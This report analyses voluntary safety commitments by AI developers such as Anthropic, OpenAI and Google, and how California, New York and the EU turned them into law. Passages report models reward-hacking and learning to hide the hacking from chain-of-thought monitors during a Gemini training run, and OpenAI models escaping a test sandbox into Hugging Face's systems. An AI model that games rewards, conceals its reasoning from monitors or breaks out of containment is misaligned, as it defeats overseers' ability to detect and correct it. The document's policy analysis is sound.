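# Informal commitments by AI developers and their role in AI governance

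## What counts as an informal commitment

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders examine them, protect them from theft and, in some cases, hold a model back if they cannot make it safe. No law required most of these promises when the companies made them. In July 2023, the White House collected an early set of promises from seven companies. It published them as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

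That description assumes that promises lead to law. California has since passed a law whose central requirement is a document that several companies were already writing voluntarily, which fits the assumption. It is harder to establish whether laws, audits and treaties depend on such promises, and whether companies keep them when doing so hurts their business. Answering either question requires some definitions.

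### Developers, promises and formal instruments

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Official texts define the category differently. The White House's 2023 list covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it excluded a company that had only caught up with the leaders. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (the full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents). "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, have heavier duties. A fixed threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated, so the law requires a state department to review the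 definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

An informal commitment is a public promise by a developer about its own future conduct that no law required it to make. A promise can be informal even when a government is involved. For example, the September 2026 accord on safety controls is an informal commitment because it is voluntary, although President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies and called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

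A formal instrument is a law, a treaty, a mandatory audit, or a regulatory body with legal authority over developers or states. Promises can overlap almost entirely with legal duties. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Anthropic still presents its own policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary, and says it handles legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy in separate documents. Whether a Californian court could enforce one of its promises therefore probably depends on which document contains it.

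In an audit, an independent examiner compares what a company did with a written standard and reports the result. The auditor does not normally judge whether the standard is good. An audit is a formal instrument only where a law requires it, so the outside audits promised in the September 2026 accord are informal.

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. A state that has joined one must carry it out in good faith and may not drop it because its preferences have changed. Treaties ordinarily bind companies only through domestic law, and even a binding treaty may be weakly enforced. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty in the field, but one that lacks a robust mechanism for reporting or enforcing compliance.

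A regulator is a public body that a legislature has given power over an industry, typically to issue rules, demand information and penalise breaches. California has no single regulator for AI. Its Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and its Attorney General can sue, but developers do not need approval from either to release a model.

### From soft law to hard law

Scholars of international relations and law have found it more useful to treat formality as a scale than to draw a clean line between formal and informal. The standard account, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), measures a rule along three dimensions.

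Obligation is the degree to which a rule is legally binding, so that a breach can lead to legal claims and remedies. Precision is how unambiguously the rule specifies the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Each dimension can vary independently. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and human rights, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it had no legal force.

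A vague rule can still be hard law if a third party, such as a court, has the authority to interpret and enforce it. The Sherman Act, the basic American competition statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a phrase that had little definite meaning until courts had applied it in many cases. Where no such court exists, Abbott and colleagues observe, the actors governed by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. Obligation also varies in degree. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

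The scale deliberately leaves out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. A declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a treaty. If Abbott and colleagues had included compliance in the definition, researchers could not have used it to test whether harder law produces better compliance. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states and firms often prefer soft law, so its use does not always mean that they failed to agree on something stronger.

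One promise and one law, SB 53, show how the scale works for AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

| Dimension | Seoul promise on stopping (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: the companies adopted it as a voluntary commitment | High: large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, on pain of up to $1 million per violation |
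| Precision | Low to middling: a firm verb, but each company sets its own thresholds | Mixed: exact deadlines, such as 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but little on what a framework must require |
| Delegation | Very low: companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | Fairly high: the Attorney General sues and a court decides, though no outside auditor checks compliance |

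The Seoul promise is more categorical than most statutes. Its weakness is that the company that wants to release a model also chooses the threshold and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. SB 53 is some way below the top of the scale. The law sets exact requirements for paperwork and timing, but it mostly requires each developer to describe its own approach to deciding which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. A company that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it would seem to comply. The maximum penalty for a single violation is also less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to incur it.

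So the two instruments differ a good deal in obligation and delegation and much less in content. In both, the developer writes the standard.

### Commitments, goals, predictions and marketing

Company documents mix several kinds of statement, and only some are commitments. A useful test is to ask what would entitle an outsider to call a given statement broken.

The version of Anthropic's policy in effect since July 2026 includes the commitment "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections." ASL-3 is the company's name for a package of safeguards that includes filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. The sentence identifies who will act and sets a minimum standard for what they will do. If Anthropic weakened those filters, it would break a promise.

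The same table cell also contains a prediction: "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column." The criteria are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and the company adds that it cannot offer guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. If Anthropic stopped meeting the criteria, its prediction would have been wrong, but it would not have broken a promise.

Goals are harder to tell apart from commitments, because both can be worded the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote, "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method for classifier guards." (A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards; classifier guards are the filters.) The company set a target date of 1 January 2027 and rated its confidence of success as "moderate". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October. Missing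 the target date would not have been a breach, despite the word "will", because Anthropic's policy describes everything on that roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

Marketing is easy to rule out as a commitment. On the same website, Anthropic describes itself as "working to build reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", and nothing would contradict that description unless the company closed down.

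Holden Karnofsky, who worked with the evaluation organisation METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, argues that statements short of a firm commitment can matter too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that one purpose of such policies was to make companies hurry to get safeguards ready. A promise need not be ironclad to do this, he says, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. Anthropic seems to take a similar view of its roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the company accepts that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it.

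This is a fair point about what happens inside a company, but it is less useful to outsiders who have to plan around the promise. A rival deciding whether to hold back its own model, or a legislator deciding whether a law is necessary, needs to know what the company will do when its plans change. They can't learn this from a goal that the company may revise.

### The claim that law depends on promises

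The White House commitments (July), the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September) and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England all date from 2023. The Seoul commitments, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention followed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models. The Paris summit took place in February 2025. SB 53, a later Californian bill on frontier models, became law that September and took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September, a day before the September 2026 accord. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and listed his company's voluntary steps towards it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve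 safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models that month.

In the United States, the promises came before the law. That order is weak evidence that formal instruments depend on informal standards, since a legislature may write existing practice into law simply because nobody will oppose it. The claim also has three versions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

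The version of the claim about law is that legislators take the content of their rules from company practice. California's legislators described SB 53 in roughly this way. They found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and they justified a mandate on the ground that reporting was too uneven. The signatories of the September 2026 accord likewise accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify" their steps. The claim could mean only that borrowing from company practice is convenient, or it could mean that a workable law is impossible without an existing practice to borrow. A single safeguard that a legislature invented, imposed and made to work would be strong evidence against the second reading.

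According to the audit version, an auditor can check only what the company has recorded and will let the auditor see. Test results, incident logs, access to the model and a written standard must all be in place before the audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement. A state could compel companies to keep records, as tax authorities do, but it is unclear whether it could compel good records of a kind that nobody has yet learned to keep.

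The treaty version holds that a treaty between states to limit the training of AI models would work only if the companies running the data centres were willing to report honestly and to stop when told. But a government can use courts, inspectors and police against its own companies, and may not need their goodwill. Experience with other dangerous technologies offers some evidence about which view is right.

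Some writers question how much informal commitments can achieve without law. After the White House announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether the promises would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation", and that their force without legislation was unclear. Csernatoni argues that without enforcement companies can pick which guidelines to follow. SB 53 is compatible with these doubts, since it took a practice that companies had begun and added a penalty for ignoring it. A developer may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

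## The forms that commitments take

A commitment has five working parts: a trigger, the conduct it requires, someone who judges whether the company has complied, an escape clause, and a procedure for amending it. Companies seldom set out all five, and some well-known promises lack two or three. SB 53's 30-day rule for rewriting a framework concerns only the amendment procedure.

### Five working parts

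Suppose a company promised: "If our model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, we will not release it until outside testers have failed to get past its filters."

The trigger is the event that makes the duty apply, here reaching a level of skill in biology. It is only useful if people can agree on whether it has happened, so "can guide a novice" would need a test that specified which novices, which virus and how much help. Some promises, such as a ban on a particular use, have no trigger because they always apply.

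The required conduct is what the company must do, or not do, once the trigger occurs. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but outsiders can't see much of the conduct that companies promise, such as limiting which employees can copy a model's files.

Whoever judges whether a company kept a conditional commitment must determine whether the trigger happened and whether the company then did what it promised. Different parties may make these two judgments. Suppose a company promises to add filters if its model is dangerous enough to need them, and to have outsiders test those filters. The company still decides whether the model is that dangerous.

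Amending a promise is easy to confuse with using an escape clause. An amendment replaces the text from then on, while a company that uses an escape clause leaves the text unchanged and argues that circumstances excuse it, for example because a rival has already released something just as dangerous. A company that can amend its promise overnight has little use for an escape clause.

These parts correspond loosely to the scale that Abbott and colleagues devised for law, which covers obligation, precision and delegation. Precision depends on the trigger and the conduct, and delegation depends on the judge. The terms for amendment and escape determine how much obligation remains once the promise becomes hard to keep.

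### Promises made to governments

The White House list of July 2023 takes the simplest form, eight practices with few conditions. The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). These tests were to cover hacking, control of physical equipment, the ability of a model to copy itself, and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The companies also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made images and sound, and publish a report on each significant new model.

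The other three commitments are looser. Companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks, "prioritize" research on problems such as bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with challenges like cancer and climate change. It is hard to imagine how a company could break the last commitment.

Even for the models within the list's narrow scope, the testing promise applies only to "major public releases". A company that kept a powerful model for its own use could therefore skip the tests without breaking the promise, although it would still have to protect the weights. The list has no amendment procedure. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but did not specify whose regulations. It is unclear whether a state law such as SB 53, which covers only some of the eight items, ends any of them.

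Nobody has the job of judging compliance. This matters less for the public reports, because anyone can see whether a report exists. It is harder to assess what a report leaves out, since companies need only publish the dangerous-capability test results they can responsibly disclose. A promise to give something to a particular body is easier to check, because that body knows whether it has received it. At the Bletchley summit, for instance, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

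In a second round in September 2023, eight more companies made promises: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Several of them did not train the most powerful general-purpose models, so a scope like July's would have required little of them.

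The Seoul commitments of May 2024 added the promise to stop to what the Washington list had covered. The signatories also came from more countries, and included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea. In the text archived by AGORA, each company promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them.

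The duties then build up in steps. A company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It monitors how close the model is to a threshold, and continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. It promises to stop altogether only "in the extreme", where "mitigations cannot be applied". That promise does not cover a company that thinks a fix is possible but has not yet built one. The milder duty to continue only below the threshold should still stop such a company from going ahead, though the company also makes that judgment itself.

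Governments could have set the thresholds instead of leaving them to the companies. At the end of the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' text allows for this by saying that their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" that their home governments have joined, but without such an agreement, each company's own threshold applies.

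The Seoul text lets companies withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justifies, though they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The promise to stop has no such exception, but companies may change their whole approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons, and a company in difficulty could use that freedom to get out of the promise.

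### If-then commitments in company frameworks

In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will have a certain protection in place before going further. OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework. In 2026, one of the framework's most serious triggers was met for the first time.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a person directing each step. Two weeks earlier OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that it did and therefore required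 stronger safeguards.

OpenAI made that judgement itself, against its interest in a quick and cheap release. This is some evidence that a company can judge honestly whether its own trigger has been met, but not strong evidence, because a Critical rating also advertises how powerful the model is.

In the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal safety group advises and the company's leaders decide. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, internal assessors depend on the company they assess, which can reorganise them when it likes. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR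 and Transluce, that would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It lets outsiders see the evidence but does not give them the power to decide.

The amendment procedure matters most when a trigger is about to be met. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. Such a rewrite may well improve the rules, since the company has just learned what the old ones failed to anticipate. But an outsider who had planned around the old text would not have known which rules would apply to the first model to reach the threshold.

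Developers commonly revise these documents. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three versions of Google's framework between May 2024 and September 2025. The third covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory approach to models that pursue their own aims. Google then publishes its findings for each model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the model with the framework's capability levels in each area, and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

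OpenAI's 2025 text also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. This makes the framework partly a competitor-contingent commitment, one whose content depends on what rivals do. OpenAI had made another competitor-contingent promise in 2018, but that one would require more of the company rather than less, because it would have to stop competing if a rival succeeded.

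### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit research organisation. The document concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

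The reason it gave was the fear of a race that left no time for safety precautions. A developer with a competitor close behind has a reason to skip tests that take months. If the competitor stops competing and helps instead, the leader has time to run them. This promise addresses the competitive pressure that makes companies' other promises hard to keep, and it does so more directly than any of them.

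OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence, but the condition for doing so is hard to judge. OpenAI's example was a rival more likely than not to succeed within two years. Somebody would have to estimate those odds from outside the rival's laboratory, and also decide whether the rival had good values, took safety seriously and was ahead. The Charter does not assign this task to anyone, so in practice it falls to OpenAI. A company that believes it is leading, or that distrusts its competitors, is unlikely to find that the condition has been met. The Charter is also vague about what OpenAI would have to do. "Stop competing" could mean ending a training run or withdrawing every product, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements that it would have to negotiate with the rival at the time.

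AGI has also been an awkward trigger in a commercial contract. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, traced the history of a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. He called the clause "weird" and looked to the Charter for a definition of AGI. The clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

A day earlier, OpenAI had published a new statement of principles that did not include the promise to stop and assist. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The evidence for this is unclear, because the new statement does not withdraw the clause, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact. In the new statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to be open about "when, how,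 and why our operating principles change", but he does not mention the clause or explain its absence.

The nearest thing to a replacement is a passage in which Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is a prediction, so OpenAI cannot break it. By November, OpenAI was arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The essay also proposes limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, so OpenAI still worries about the race. It wants to address the problem through shared rules instead of withdrawing from the race itself.

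The status of OpenAI's Charter is hard to settle because the document has no amendment procedure. OpenAI has not repealed the clause that commits it to helping a rival, but a rival would be unwise to count on that help.

### Refusals of certain uses

In its Charter, OpenAI also commits to avoid enabling uses of its technology that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This commitment applies without any triggering event, but the word "unduly" leaves OpenAI to decide how much concentration of power is too much. Such limits might change over time. Altman says OpenAI will be cautious while it is uncertain and relax constraints as evidence accumulates, but he does not say who would review the evidence.

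Unlike the other forms, refusals have a natural witness, the customer who wanted what the company won't allow. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unfettered military use of its models, the government knew at once and, as Desmarais recounts, labelled the company a supply chain risk. When a company gives in, the customer has no reason to complain, and both sides can keep the terms confidential. The public is therefore more likely to hear about a refusal that holds than about one that fails.

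The table lists the five parts for each form. The last row covers a norm of technical practice, which is a shared understanding among developers about how to train models and has no single founding text.

| Form | Trigger | Required conduct | Who judges | Amendment | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House list (2023) | For testing, a major public release of a model stronger than those of July 2023 | Eight practices, including red-teaming and public reports | Nobody named | No procedure; ends when regulation covers the same issues | Companies may hold back test results that are unsafe to publish |
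| Seoul commitments (2024) | Thresholds that each company sets | Reduce the risk or, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" | Allowed, with public reasons | For transparency only |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A stated capability, such as "Critical" in cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, on internal advice | OpenAI may rewrite it | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
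| Charter promise to rivals (2018) | A safety-minded rival is close to AGI and ahead | Stop competing and assist | Nobody named | No procedure | None stated; details left to later agreements |
| Charter promise on harmful uses (2018) | None; always applies | Do not enable the use | Nobody named | No procedure | None stated, but "unduly" leaves room |
| Norm on model reasoning | None; applies to every training run | Do not reward or penalise what the model writes in its reasoning | The developer | No common text to amend | None stated |

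### A technical norm: leaving the model's reasoning alone

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, which gives developers a way to supervise them. A second program can read this text and raise an alarm if, say, the model plans to alter a test instead of fixing the software that failed it. In August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI included wider monitoring of this kind among the safeguards it was strengthening. Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing. Companies are thus starting to rely on readable reasoning to meet their other commitments.

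The reasoning is useful only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. If the grader also deducts points for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. The second option keeps the points that the shortcut earns, so training may well push the model towards it, and the monitor can then no longer detect the cheating from the reasoning.

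The norm is therefore that graders should not reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Following it takes some restraint, because a developer who reads a model's plan to cheat must correct the behaviour without penalising the plan.

Google broke the norm by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report. During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent, but the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more common.

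Some arithmetic shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported an improvement of more than half while cheating rose by a quarter.

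Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the reasoning mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the original run. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large one. At the end of the original run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two in three hacks, so monitoring it had become much less useful but still had some value.

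The norm's central requirement is clear, since a reward either depends on the reasoning text or does not. Indirect effects are open to argument, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. But no one is in place to judge compliance, and only people who can see how a developer set up a training run know what the grader could read. The public learned of Google's mistake because Google looked for it in an old run and published the result. If a company made the same mistake and kept quiet, its model's reasoning would look cleaner than before, which would make the breach harder to detect.

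Tests on a finished model are a poor substitute. One test measures how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought when asked. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. A high score is a reason to trust the model's reasoning less, but it does not show whether a grader ever penalised that reasoning, because the model might have acquired the skill in another way.

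The White House list also has no one to judge compliance, but anyone can see when a public report is missing. Outsiders can't check a promise about conduct inside a company unless they are allowed to look. For the norm on reasoning, developers would need to record what each grader could read in every training run and let an independent examiner inspect those records. OpenAI's embedded assessors, whose work covers its monitoring systems, could in principle carry out the inspection.

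The record could form part of the structured safety documentation that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026. OpenAI believes developers should have this documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls the most rigorous version, a full safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, "an aspirational north star", and expects its guidelines to change.

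## How company commitments become law

A developer can revise its own safety documents whenever it likes, until a legislature requires those documents and penalises the developer for not following them. Frontier safety frameworks began as one company's idea and became a legal duty in a little over two years.

### From a policy to a penalty

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to write one before the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. The deadline seems to have worked. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Seven months later, California's legislators were able to call frameworks an industry best practice and make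 them compulsory.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and sets a civil penalty for failing to comply with it. The state can therefore enforce commitments that a company wrote for itself. For example, if a company's framework promises that outside testers will examine every new model for biological risks before release, skipping that testing breaks the law. A competitor whose framework doesn't include this promise can legally release a similar model without outside testing.

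The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from models that a company uses only internally. Developers must describe how they "approach" each one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law's minimum requirement was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

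In February 2026, Johnston's group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this. Johnston found it embarrassing that OpenAI might have missed even the minimum that SB 53 requires. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. But a company has little incentive to clarify a sentence when the ambiguity could serve as its defence. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for the frameworks companies write, although it tells courts to construe the act itself liberally.

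Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so enforcement depends on one office's staff and priorities. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme.

SB 53 also contains duties that legislators did not take from company frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are already common in other regulated fields. Including them in SB 53 counts against the strong form of the dependence claim, that legislators can write workable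 rules only by copying what AI companies already do.

The reporting duty in California's AI law is less significant because it did not work when it first mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report this to the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. One category requires no actual harm. It covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED interprets that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That is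 debatable, since OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and not deception, but even if the exclusion does not apply, the category also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The gap was partly deliberate. The California Legislature narrowed some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a committee's list of late changes to the bill. It could have adopted a broader definition without a precedent in company practice.

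### New York copies California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026.

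The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks. At this stage New York's legislature was copying California's, so company practice reached New York through California's law.

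New York kept some differences. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and they have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting requirements by regulation. That power could be the most important difference, because it lets the office respond to an incident like the one at Hugging Face without waiting for a new statute.

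The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California had made the same 90% cut, from $10 million to $1 million, late in the passage of SB 53.

These cuts help separate two explanations of why both laws ended up so close to what companies were already doing. One is that legislators can't regulate well beyond existing practice, because nobody knows what a new duty would require. This might explain why New York dropped a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but it does not explain a tenfold cut in fines, since legislators can set a large fine without any tested practice to draw on. The other explanation is that companies bargain hardest against duties they have not already accepted. KQED reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 53 only after legislators softened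 it to overcome industry resistance. Bargaining power probably explains at least part of the resemblance between law and practice.

Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Europe sets the duty first

The European Union, by contrast, settled the main terms of its AI Act in December 2023, before most developers had frameworks; Anthropic's was almost the only one in existence. The Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

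The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter resembles a company framework. A signatory defines levels of risk, decides in advance which levels it would accept, tests its model, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. The chapter is stricter than most company policies in some respects. For example, it normally requires independent outside evaluation, and the company must send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office.

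Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show this by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company can be fined for breaching the Act, but not for departing from the Code alone. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

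So European legislators could impose a duty to manage these risks before there was an established practice. The experts who later specified what the duty required could draw on company frameworks, and the Code's resemblance to those frameworks suggests that they did. The Code may also have influenced company frameworks in turn. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and Google added that risk to its own framework two months after the Code appeared.

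| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same, with more detail on each subject | Adopt a framework, then assess and reduce systemic risks, as a way of complying with the AI Act |
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
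| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the Code; under the Act, 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a separate office that makes rules and polices disclosure filings | European Commission |
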